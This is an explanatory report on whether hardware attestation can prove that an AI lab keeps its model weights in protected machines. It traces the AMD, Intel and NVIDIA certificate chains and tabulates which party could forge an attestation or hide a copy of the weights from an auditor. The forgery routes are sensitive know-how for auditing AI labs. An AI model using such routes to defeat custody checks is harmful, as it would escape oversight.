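# Who must be trusted when hardware attestation is used to prove custody of AI model weights

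## What an attestation of weight custody claims, and who is being checked

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about its hardware and the software running on it, which others can check remotely. Several companies now apply this to the weights of AI models, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer's safeguards don't apply, so regulators, insurers and customers have reason to ask how an AI lab guards them. A lab can answer with a custody claim, which is a claim that only protected hardware running approved code ever decrypts its weights, and offer signed attestations as evidence.

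Those signatures are only as trustworthy as the parties behind them. The chip vendor, which designs the chip, certifies the signing keys. The cloud operator, which runs the machines, physically controls the hardware. A government may be able to order either company to help it. Anyone judging a custody claim has to decide how far to trust each of these parties, which depends on what the evidence contains.

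On an ordinary server, data in use sits unencrypted in memory, where an administrator can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps the code and data inside it encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine. Cloud providers usually sell this protection as a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so they need protection there too. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* pairs the processor's TEE with the confidential mode of the company's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The industry calls the whole approach confidential computing.

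### How a machine obtains the key

The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary storage. What needs guarding is the decryption key, which a service called a key broker holds and gives only to machines that pass a check. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by a company that sells such a system, lays out the exchange for a developer who licenses a model to a customer. With the chip's part filled in from Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the confidential machines that the big clouds offer, it runs like this:

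1. The lab encrypts the weights and ships them to wherever the model will run. It gives the key to the broker, with a policy that describes which software may have it.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. As the software loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that comes out different if anyone has changed even one bit. This hash is the measurement.
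3. The virtual machine asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a random number that it will use only once, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. The chip puts the measurement, its firmware versions and the random number into a report and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip vendor.
5. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with reference values, the measurements of software that someone has already approved.
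6. If they match, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts to serve the model. A machine that fails the check keeps a file it cannot read.

The check is useful only if the last step happens. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the specifications in this field, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files attestations in a log nobody reads.

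In a custody claim, "approved code" means the code that the chip measured, which can be a small part of the software that runs. Eisoldt and colleagues report that the launch measurement on AMD's SEV-SNP typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine, and leaves out the operating system and the file system. A technique called measured direct boot adds hashes of the operating system's kernel, the initial disk image and the start-up options. Intel's TDX has one register for the state at launch and four more that software can extend afterwards, so the record can cover more software if the system's builders design it to.

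Confidential AI ran into the same gap in a different way. Each of its servers runs many containers (separately packaged programs) inside one attested environment. Two groups of containers on the same server present the same attestation even though they run different code, so a broker that checked only the launch measurement would let any of them fetch a key meant for another. The company therefore had to construct a separate identity for each workload. An auditor who hears that "the serving environment is attested" should ask for the list of what went into the hash, down to the program that reads the weights.

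A measurement describes the software as it loaded, and attestation cannot approve in advance what people with legitimate access will later tell that software to do. *INTCC* (2026), a design for confidential computing in which users keep issuing new commands, starts from this weakness. A model server with a bug that leaks weights would also still pass attestation, because its measurement would be correct. NVIDIA lists application flaws among the things its architecture does not protect against.

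### Who does what

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gave these exchanges a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, published it as "informational". It has the organisation's consensus, but it is outside the standards track and specifies no protocol. It defines roles by the messages each produces and consumes. The right-hand column below lists the parties that would ordinarily fill these roles when a lab makes a custody claim.

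| Role | What it does | Who usually fills it in a custody claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The server that runs the model, including its GPUs where they attest too |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign honestly | The chip vendor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good values | The chip vendor for firmware; the lab for its own serving software |
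| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The lab, its cloud operator or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key broker, and behind it the outsider |

The reference values row is split between the manufacturer and the lab. Birkholz and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply these values, which makes sense for firmware. But a lab writes its own serving software, and usually only the lab can say which hash is correct. A match then proves that the machine runs the software the lab intended. A signature can't prove that this software keeps the weights from leaving, because that depends on the source code. The Trusted Computing Group accordingly holds that a software hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to an audit or to published code.

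A larger difficulty is that a custody claim has two relying parties. *RFC 9334* includes a use case with only one, in which a manufacturer sells devices with a machine learning model inside and wants to stop attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", from seeing it. The relying party there is the manufacturer's own service, which releases the key, so it is on the same side as the model owner. In a custody claim, the lab's broker still decides whether to release the key, and the auditor or regulator becomes the second relying party. That person has nothing to grant or withhold at the moment of the check, and sees the evidence only if the lab passes it on.

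How the machine passes on its evidence affects who can choose the verifier. Under what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. Under their background-check model, the machine hands the raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. With the passport model, the outsider needs to trust only the party that signed the result, but the lab or its host may have picked that party. With raw evidence, an auditor can choose the verifier or run one, provided that the auditor can get the reference values and the vendor's certificates.

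Birkholz and colleagues state in *RFC 9334* that one entity may hold several of these roles, in any combination. A company that designed its own chips, ran its own data centres, operated the verifier and wrote the policy could therefore describe its system accurately in the RFC's terms, and a regulator would learn from the description only that a single company held every role in the table.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

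In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside protected hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt to turn key release into a shared specification. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a Python toolkit and a public test suite. OPAQUE designed it for developers whose customers increasingly want to run frontier models on infrastructure they control, sometimes in clouds that keep everything within one country's borders. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. With the manifest, the developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machines prove that they meet those conditions. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

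The broker uses a single exchange to decide whether to release the decryption key. It issues a single-use challenge. The processor's attestation, together with the GPU's where the conditions require it, binds that challenge to a measurement of the running workload and to a transport key, so only this launch of this workload can open the reply. The broker then checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness of the evidence. It seals the decryption key to the workload only after these checks, and any mismatch ends the exchange without a key.

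OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which is reassuring about the software but irrelevant to the hardware.

Anyone who downloads the manifest gets a much weaker demonstration. The public quickstart runs the broker and the workload together in one ordinary Python process, on synthetic evidence, with a placeholder instead of a key. The conformance suite has 91 checks at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), all of which test the protocol's logic against invented certificate roots. The suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs, which is a serious omission for weight custody because a large model's weights are in GPU memory while the model runs. A lab that passes the suite has shown that its code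 follows the protocol, but it needs a separate test, run on the hardware that will hold the weights, to show that its machines are genuine.

Testing the protocol also cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, because a valid signature looks the same either way. Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are documented, and that OPAQUE refers readers to that research without claiming to have solved the problem. How much this matters depends on who has access to the machines, and therefore on the cloud operator.

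Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, summed up the manifest's purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The developer writes the conditions for its own protection. A regulator who accepts the manifest as evidence about the developer is using it for something it was not designed to do.

### The owner as suspect

Confidential computing began as a way for customers to rent machines from a cloud provider they did not trust. Eisoldt and colleagues trace it to research systems such as Haven, Scone and Graphene-SGX, in which the customer controlled the workload, the cloud provider only supplied resources, and the hardware vendor was responsible for keeping the two apart. They use the usual threat model, which assumes that the attacker may control the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), and that the hardware works as its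 designers intended.

Later work keeps the same roles. *TrustMee* (2026), a proposal for simplifying verification, assumes that nobody can make the chip sign false claims and that the adversary cannot compromise the verifier or the relying party. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the verifier is the party that owns the workload's secrets, and the threat model assumes that the provider's software may be hostile but its premises are trustworthy. NVIDIA describes a three-way distrust among model owners, infrastructure providers and the tenants whose data the model processes. The tenants worry about their data, but nobody in this account doubts what the model owner does with its own weights. *INTCC* goes furthest by adding a second adversary, the people who process someone else's data inside the protected machine, but it still treats the owner of the secret as the party that needs protection.

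A custody claim reverses this, because the lab owns the secret and is also the party being checked. In the original setting, the party that checks the attestation is the one with something to lose, so it has good reason to check strictly. A lab that wanted to deceive its regulator would have the opposite incentive. It could approve a version of its serving software that can export the weights, or keep a second copy of the key outside the broker. The measurements would still match the reference values, and every signature would be genuine.

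The reversal also changes what collusion means. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential safety audits, states the ordinary guarantee: a provider and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, so a user who thinks that unlikely can regard the protection as strong. This is reasonable for a customer, since the two companies would be conspiring against someone who pays them and would face an angry client if caught. When the customer is the lab, however, it is a potential conspirator rather than the victim, and it needs only one accomplice. That could be a vendor willing to certify a false signer, or an operator willing to tamper with a machine in its own building, which threat models like the one in *Proof of Cloud* exclude by assumption. The accomplice would be doing a client a favour, and nobody involved would have a grievance to report. A lab that owns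 the data centre or designs the chip may need no accomplice at all. The Trusted Computing Group observes that separate vendors and operators make collusion less likely, but adds that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

Custody claims call for suspicion of the party making them, and researchers on arms-control-style agreements for AI start from that suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the owner of the workload the Prover and expects it to cheat. The Prover might, for instance, overstate the computing power its declared work used by claiming to have run a job more times than it did, or by submitting code containing computations it never carries out. The paper gives confidential computing a supporting role, analysing secret data without exposing it, and also considers checks that depend less on the Prover's own account, such as re-running part of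 a workload and taking analog measurements of the chips.

Attestation against a device's owner has a precedent. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract the device's keys, citing mobile phones and the FIDO authenticators people use to log in to websites. The website relies on the authenticator even though the user holds it. But such a device can generate its secret internally and never release it, whereas weights come out of a training run. Unless the lab trained inside attested machines from the start, it had the weights in readable form before it encrypted them. An attestation is evidence only about the machine that produced it, not about copies of the weights held elsewhere.

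## Tracing the chain of signatures to the parties who could lie

An attestation report ends in a signature, which proves only that someone with a particular private key signed it. To find out whose key it was, a verifier checks a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain chip or company. That certificate is signed with another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to a root of trust, a key that no higher authority vouches for. Verifiers accept the root because they trust the company that published it. An auditor with the raw report can use public documents to follow the chain and list who holds each key. Any key holder on that list could have lied, or lost the key to someone who did.

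The verifier must get the root certificate separately from the evidence. On AMD machines, the host's hypervisor can supply the certificates that a virtual machine hands over with its report, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. This is safe for certificates below the root, because each needs a valid signature from the one above. But anyone can make a root certificate with AMD's name in it and sign a whole chain beneath it, so a verifier that accepts the root from the machine under test cannot tell a forged chain from a real one. It should get the root from AMD and reject any chain that ends in a different one.

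### AMD: one chip, or one cloud

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of three keys. The AMD Root Key (ARK) is at the top and signs its own certificate. It also signs the certificate of the AMD SEV Key (ASK). The ASK signs the certificate of the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the VCEK signs the attestation report. AMD has a separate ARK and ASK for each of its main server generations, and their certificates last 25 years.

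Each chip computes its VCEK from secrets unique to that chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lets a chip compute the keys for its installed firmware and older versions, but never for newer ones. If a flaw in old firmware lets someone steal a VCEK, the stolen key won't match the certificate for the repaired version. This helps an auditor only if the verifier refuses reports from the old version, because the old certificate stays valid for seven years. AMD can't use the standard revocation list to withdraw only one chip's certificate, because the list identifies certificates by serial number and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero.

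The VCEK certificate contains the chip's hardware identifier and its firmware versions, so a relying party can tell which processor signed the report. Over several months, an auditor could count the distinct processors in a lab's reports and compare them with an inventory. The certificate does not record where the processor is or who owns it.

Cloud operators can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled operator, one per processor generation, and computes the VLEK from the seed and the firmware version. To request the key, the operator sends AMD's key service the identifier of the machine that will use it. AMD encrypts the key material so that only that machine's processor can decrypt it, and the operator loads the package without being able to read the VLEK. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that this arrangement lets workloads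 move between machines in the same cloud.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) gives this key its own intermediate authority, the AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK), which is alongside the ASK and under the ARK. Eisoldt and colleagues describe the ASK as signing both kinds of certificate, but AMD's document is the better authority on its keys. The VLEK certificate lists the cloud operator and the firmware versions but has no field identifying the chip.

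A VLEK signature therefore shows that a processor to which AMD supplied this operator's key signed the report, but not which processor. All the operator's machines with the same processor generation and firmware version sign with the same key, so an auditor can't count them from the certificates. The report has a field for the chip's identifier, but a masking setting can fill it with zeroes. A stolen VLEK is also more dangerous than a stolen VCEK, because someone who extracted it from one server could sign for all the operator's servers of that generation and firmware version, whereas a VCEK works for only one chip.

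A virtual machine can normally choose which of the two keys signs its report, but AMD lets the operator override the choice in several ways. The operator can disable the VCEK for a virtual machine, which leaves only the VLEK. It can also switch off the chip's key altogether, which fills the report's signature field with zeroes. And it can make the report state an older firmware version than the one installed, though the firmware rejects a newer one. This last setting has a legitimate use, which is to give customers time to fetch the certificates for new firmware before the new key comes into service.

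Several other fields deserve an auditor's attention, because a perfectly genuine report can describe a machine that protects very little:

- The guest policy, which the owner of the virtual machine sets at launch, has a bit that permits debugging. The interface includes a command that decrypts the memory of a guest for the host when debugging is on. A lab could launch its model server this way and still present a valid signature.
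- Another policy bit permits a migration agent, a second virtual machine that may export the state of the first so that it can continue on other hardware. The report includes the agent's identifier, and an auditor would need to know what software the agent runs.
- The host can replace the firmware while virtual machines keep running. The report therefore gives the version at launch as well as the current one. A virtual machine that started under flawed firmware could already have lost its secrets before the update.
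- The host can request a signed report about a virtual machine without asking it. Such a report has a distinctive value in one field and no data from the guest, so it cannot answer a verifier's random number.

With only the ASK, AMD could certify a new key for a chip that does not exist, or a second key for a chip that does, and use it to sign a false report. It could also sign with a real chip's own key if it can compute that key, and its specifications suggest that it can. The key service issues VCEK certificates on request, even for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released yet. To write such a certificate, AMD must be able to work out the public half of a key that the chip itself has never computed. The service also encrypts each VLEK under a transport key derived from a secret unique to the receiving chip. AMD doesn't state that it keeps every chip's secrets, but it is hard to see how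 the service would work if AMD kept nothing of the kind.

One of the two methods would be easier for an outsider to catch. If AMD certified a second key for a real chip, there would be two public keys for the same chip and firmware version, and anyone who had kept the first could prove that something was wrong. A signature made with the chip's real key would leave no such evidence. AMD generates each certificate on request and doesn't store it in the key service, so an outsider has to save copies from the start to have something to compare.

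### Intel: from the certificate authority to the quote

Intel's chain is longer because two pieces of software on the server take part in signing. When a TDX virtual machine asks for attestation, Intel's TDX module writes a report with the measurements, the platform's security version and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies, usually a random number from the verifier. The module protects this report with a code that only the same machine can check. Eisoldt and colleagues describe the next step, in which the report goes to the quoting enclave, a small program inside SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report, called a quote, then goes to the verifier.

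The quoting enclave creates the attestation key on the server when the operator sets the machine up, so Intel hasn't seen it in advance. A second enclave certifies the key by signing its public half with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). enclaive's *DCAP Attestation Framework*, documentation from a confidential computing vendor, explains that the PCK is derived from keys in the hardware and is unique to the device and its firmware level. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK through one of two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA or the Platform CA, both under Intel's root.

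The chain of signatures runs from the quote through the attestation key, the PCK and the intermediate authority to Intel's root. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a verifier can then check that the signatures lead to Intel, that every TDX component is at an acceptable version, that the measurements match the expected values, and that the supplied data matches the verifier's random number or key. Like the VCEK, the PCK identifies one platform but not its location.

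How Intel handles the keys behind the PCK depends on how many processors the server has. For a machine with one processor, the operator can request a PCK certificate without registering anything first, which suggests that Intel already has what it needs from manufacture. A server with several processors generates its own platform root keys and sends them to Intel in a file called the platform manifest. If the operator registers the server directly, Intel stores the root keys and uses them to derive the public half of each new PCK. If the operator sends the manifest only with a certificate request, Intel derives the PCK's public half and then discards the root keys. The CachedKeys flag in the certificate shows which route the operator took.

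AI labs are likely to face this choice, because large GPU servers often have more than one processor. The machine in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) had two Intel Xeons. If the stored root keys are enough to compute the private half of the PCK, Intel or an intruder in its registration service could sign as any server with the flag set to true. Setting the flag to false reduces this risk, although the outsider has only Intel's word that it discards the keys. Intel could still certify a made-up key, as any company with its own certificate authority can.

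Anyone who extracts the attestation key from the quoting enclave can forge a quote for a virtual machine that never existed, with whatever measurements the verifier expects. The quoting enclave runs in SGX, so TDX attestation depends on the security of both SGX and TDX.

### NVIDIA GPUs, and how many one attestation covers

The processor's report covers the virtual machine but not the GPUs, so each GPU signs its own report. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and says the key is never exposed to any software, firmware or host system. A verifier accepts the GPU's key because NVIDIA certifies it, so the chain of signatures leads back to the manufacturer, as it does for the processors.

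Before the key broker releases anything, a verifier checks the GPU's hardware report together with the processor's SEV-SNP report or TDX quote. NVIDIA offers its own service for this check, which should be assessed as part of assessing NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an auditor should ask how often the lab restarts or re-attests its machines.

Two valid signatures alone do not show that a particular GPU is attached to a particular virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver makes that connection by opening a session from inside the virtual machine to each GPU, which encrypts the commands and data that pass between processor and GPU. If the processor-side measurement leaves out the driver, an auditor has no good evidence that the session was set up honestly. On AMD machines, the launch measurement often stops at the virtual firmware, so it does not cover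 the driver by itself.

Attested work can run across several GPUs on some hardware, although older papers often treat it as limited to one, which would rule out large models. That limit did apply to some hardware until recently. The August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 for single-GPU use only, but listed eight of the older Hopper GPUs together in a mode called Protected PCIe. According to a machine-generated summary on NVIDIA's developer site, that mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches that join them in one confidential virtual machine and measures both, but leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed.

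NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers can currently run eight GPUs in one confidential environment, with encrypted links between them. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran eight B200s with a single TDX virtual machine in 2026. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have roughly 1.46 terabytes, enough for many very large models. Each GPU has its own signing key, so an auditor should check for one quote from the processor side and evidence for each of the eight GPUs. A model spread over several servers needs an attested environment on each, and protection for the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that traffic, which they describe as structurally harder.

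In the study, protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3%, and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. These are a vendor's numbers, and the study assumed the system was secure. But they make it harder for a lab to use the slowdown as an excuse for serving its most valuable model outside attested hardware.

NVIDIA says that confidential computing will extend across its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and calls the platform the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. That does not establish that a single attestation covers the whole rack. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, included a June talk on NVIDIA's attestation. One of the challenges it listed was attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Until a lab can show a complete rack attestation and the list of devices in it, it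 is safer to assume that one attestation covers eight GPUs.

### Roots that the operator runs

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA sell chips to the companies that run the machines, so different companies usually hold the root key and the hardware. Some cloud providers have their own roots. Amazon designs the Nitro hardware and hypervisor beneath its cloud servers. Its Nitro Enclaves are isolated environments that a customer splits off from a virtual machine. They return attestation documents whose certificates lead back to an authority that Amazon runs. Google designs Titan, a security chip that checks a server's firmware at startup and gives the server an identity that Google's systems can recognise.

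In these systems, one company owns the building, writes the hypervisor and holds the root key. To deceive someone under an AMD or Intel root, an operator would have to tamper with a chip, steal a key or find a helper at the vendor. Under its own root, it could sign a false statement without special equipment or physical traces. The difference is smaller than it looks for someone who already has to trust the operator not to attack its own hardware, but it is large for someone worried that the operator might quietly do a client a favour, because a false signature takes almost no effort. When the lab is also the operator, its only evidence is a claim it signed itself.

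A virtual TPM can make the operator the root of trust without this being obvious. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that records hashes of the software a machine loads and signs the record. Clouds emulate it in software, one for each virtual machine. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that the hypervisor has to manage these emulations and that their permanent storage is typically a file on the host, often encrypted but with no inherent protection against tampering or being restored to an earlier version. Relying on an attestation signed by such a TPM therefore means trusting the operator, even if the server has an AMD or Intel processor. The operator has less control if the emulation runs inside the confidential virtual machine. AMD provides four privilege levels there, and a TPM at the highest level is isolated from the rest of the customer's software and can be included in AMD's launch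 measurement. An auditor should follow the certificates to find the root of trust rather than infer it from the brand of processor.

A VLEK certificate contains a cloud operator's name, but the operator isn't the root of trust, because AMD holds the key's seed and signs the certificate. The operator can't use the VLEK to sign a false report unless it extracts the key from a processor or gets AMD's help.

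### Who could forge what

The table below lists each key and the signed or approved inputs that a verifier relies on. The last two columns follow from how the keys work and do not record known abuse. "From the evidence alone" means the forged item would pass every cryptographic check.

| Key or signed input | Who holds it | What the holder could forge | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | AMD | New intermediate keys, and through them any AMD report | A verifier that kept the genuine intermediate certificates |
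| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | AMD | A certificate for an invented chip, or a second key for a real one | An outsider with an inventory of the chips or a saved copy of the real certificate |
| AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) | AMD | A certificate for a false key in any cloud operator's name | An outsider who saved the operator's genuine certificate for the same firmware |
| Chip's own key (VCEK) | The chip, and probably AMD | Any report from that chip | Nobody, from the evidence alone |
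| Cloud operator's key (VLEK) | AMD holds the seed; the operator's processors hold the key | Any report from that operator's machines of the same generation and firmware | Nobody, from the evidence alone |
| Intel root and intermediate authorities | Intel | A certificate for an invented server or a false PCK | An outsider with an inventory of servers or a saved certificate |
| Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | The server; Intel may store the keys behind it | Approval of a false attestation key | Perhaps someone who had recorded the genuine attestation key |
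| Intel attestation key | The quoting enclave on the server | Any quote from that server | Nobody, from the evidence alone |
| NVIDIA's certification of GPU keys | NVIDIA | A certificate for an invented GPU | An outsider with an inventory of the GPUs |
| Fused GPU key | The GPU | Any report from that GPU, including one that shows protection switched on when it is off | Nobody, from the evidence alone |
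| Operator-run root (such as Nitro's) | The cloud operator | Any statement about any of its machines | The operator's own staff |
| Firmware signatures and reference values | The chip vendor | Approval of firmware that leaks secrets or misreports measurements | Researchers who examine the firmware |
| Reference values for the serving software | The lab | Approval of software that can export the weights | An auditor who reads the source code and rebuilds it |
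| Verifier's signed result | The lab, its operator, a vendor or an outside service | A pass for a machine that failed | Anyone who checks the raw evidence again |

Four of the keys that could sign a false report without leaving a trace in the evidence are inside the machines. The manufacturers designed these keys so that nobody can read them out, but the machines are in the operator's building, so the operator has the best opportunity to attack the hardware that does the signing. The operator therefore belongs on the list of parties who must be trusted, although it is easy to leave off a list compiled only from signatures because it signs nothing in an AMD or Intel chain.

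The table also shows that an outsider's saved certificates and inventory of processors and GPUs would expose several kinds of forgery, without the vendor's cooperation after the first collection. An inventory written by the lab alone is weaker, since the lab could leave out any machine it wanted to hide.

### Multiplying the doubts

If a custody claim needs every party in the chain to be honest, the chance that all of them are is lower than the chance for any one. Take a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs in a rented data centre. Suppose that an auditor puts the chance of a false signature at 1% for Intel and 1% for NVIDIA, and gives the operator a 2% chance of having tampered with the machine. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the three risks are independent, the chance that none of them has occurred is:

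0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9605, or about 96%.

Each doubt has to cover every way that party's contribution could be false. Intel could lie, lose a key to a thief, or ship a flaw that somebody exploits. A court could also order it to help. Considering only these three parties, 96% is the minimum probability that the claim is true, because an operator might have tampered with the machine for some other reason and left the weights alone.

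Whether the three failures are independent matters little in this calculation. If they never happened together, the chance that all three parties were sound would be exactly 96%, which is 100% minus the sum of the doubts. If they happened together as often as possible, for example because one government could compel all three companies, the chance would be 98%, the same as the chance that the operator alone was sound. An auditor who cannot estimate how the risks are related can therefore still put the answer between 96% and 98%.

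This calculation leaves out the lab, although the lab usually approves the serving software. If the auditor has not seen the source code and puts the chance that the approved software can export the weights at 20%, the result falls to 0.9605 × 0.80, or about 77%. Even perfect chips and an honest operator could not raise it above 80%. If a review of the source code cut that doubt to 2%, the result would rise to about 94%, a far larger gain than a better processor could provide. The auditor should therefore look for the largest doubt in the chain before asking for improvements elsewhere.

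When a server has signatures from both Intel and NVIDIA, each company vouches for a different part of the machine, so a true signature from one doesn't make up for a false signature from the other. The virtual machine receives the key and decrypts the weights in memory that the processor protects. The NVIDIA driver then encrypts the weights again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. If Intel's signature is false, the operator may be able to copy the weights or the key before the weights reach the GPU, and if NVIDIA's is false, the operator may be able to copy the weights afterwards.

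Suppose each company's signature has an independent 1% chance of being false. If a claim needs both signatures to be true, the chance that both are is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If the two companies vouched for the same fact, and the claim failed only when both signatures were false, the figure would be 1 − (0.01 × 0.01), or 99.99%. Such an arrangement is possible, but putting a GPU report beside a processor quote doesn't create one.

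For the same reason, an outsider loses no cross-check when one company makes both parts. NVIDIA designs both the processors and the GPUs in the Vera Rubin rack, so its certificates would presumably cover both, and one fewer company would have to be honest. But a single compromised root at NVIDIA could then be enough to fake a report about the whole rack. Today, a forger with only NVIDIA's keys could lie about the GPUs but would still need a genuine quote from an AMD or Intel processor. How far to rely on the honesty of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel therefore depends on how each company guards its keys and what it has done when its chips failed.

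## Judging the chip vendor

A server's attestations depend on the company that designed its chips, regardless of who owns the server or what software it runs. According to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, users of confidential computing in theory have to trust only that company. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, call this "concentrated trust in one" and list what AMD's users have to believe: that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys secure, that its key service issues authentic certificates, and that the firmware on its secure processor has no exploitable flaws. The secure processor is a small separate processor on the same chip that holds the keys and signs the reports.

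A chip vendor could betray the trust placed in its attestation across its whole product line, or just once for a single customer. The single-customer case is more worrying for a custody claim, because a lab that wants to deceive a regulator needs only one false certificate or one doctored piece of firmware, and only the regulator has to believe it.

### What the factory could do

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, a draft written for blockchain projects that want to avoid depending on any one company, breaks trust in current TEEs into six assumptions:

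1. The chip's design is as secure as its maker claims.
2. The factory built the chip to that design.
3. Nobody, including the manufacturer, learned the chip's secret while making it.
4. Someone who has the chip in their hands cannot extract the secret cheaply or easily.
5. Computations inside the TEE do not leak confidential data through side channels, such as changes in power use.
6. Nobody can forge an attestation, which requires among other things that the manufacturer does not know the signing key.

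The assumption about extracting a secret from a chip in a data centre mainly concerns the operator. The other assumptions depend wholly or partly on the vendor. One of them, about whether the manufacturer itself knows the secret, has no direct equivalent in Asad and colleagues' list.

Bellemare's account of the malicious manufacturer comes from earlier work on hardware security. A designer can add a secret function that the specification doesn't mention, or a factory can alter the design while making the chip. In both cases the culprit wants to stay hidden, and the complexity of modern chips makes that easier. One dishonest employee may be enough. Bellemare also counts the manufacturer's suppliers as possible adversaries. AMD and NVIDIA pay other companies to fabricate their processors, so either could sell a compromised chip without knowing it.

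Outsiders could in principle compare a chip with its design by taking it apart layer by layer and imaging it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so Bellemare suggests destroying a random sample and using the rest. If an auditor images 50 chips out of 1,000, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is over 99% if 100 of the 1,000 were altered, but 5% if only one was. Outsiders also need a published design to compare the images with, and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA don't publish theirs. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are at an early stage.

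Altering the silicon is an awkward way for a vendor to help one lab. The vendor would have to put the change into every chip, where many people might find it, or steer the altered chips to that lab. Keeping a copy of a chip's secret is much easier.

A vendor that keeps a copy of a chip's key, or can recompute it, can sign a report in the chip's name without access to the machine. AMD can probably recompute its chips' secrets, and Intel stores the root keys of some servers. NVIDIA says that no software can read a GPU's key, but this doesn't rule out a copy kept at the factory. Testing the chip or the report would not reveal such a copy. Bellemare mentions an intermediate assumption, used in the research design Sanctum, that the manufacturer builds the chip faithfully but may try to read its key. For a large vendor, this seems more realistic than a secret circuit.

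An auditor can only ask how the vendor creates these secrets, who handles them, and whether anyone independent has watched the process. Bellemare's preferred solution is a chip that derives its key from tiny physical variations its manufacturer can't control, though researchers have broken some designs of this type.

### Certifying a device that does not exist

A vendor could certify a false device by signing a certificate for a key kept in ordinary software. Whoever held that key could then produce reports with any measurement the auditor expects, without any protected hardware.

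On AMD machines, fetching the certificate directly from AMD helps expose certificates forged with a stolen AMD key. The auditor takes the chip's identifier and firmware versions from the attestation report and requests the matching certificate from AMD's key service instead of accepting the copy that the lab sends. AMD says the service returns an error for a device identifier that does not exist, so a thief who used AMD's stolen intermediate key to invent a chip would fail this check. A thief who used it to certify a second key for a real chip would also fail, because the key in AMD's certificate would differ from the one that signed the report.

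AMD could make its service return a false certificate for a chip. But IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a page from the internet standards body, says the service has a single worldwide address, so an auditor can ask a colleague in another country to make the same request and compare the public keys. To pass that check, AMD would have to give the false certificate to everyone who requested that chip's identifier, which would leave copies of the evidence with outsiders. The same page says the interface has no methods for enumerating, so nobody can download a list of certified chips and look for one that shouldn't be there. A false certificate on the public service would probably go unnoticed unless somebody had a reason to look up that chip.

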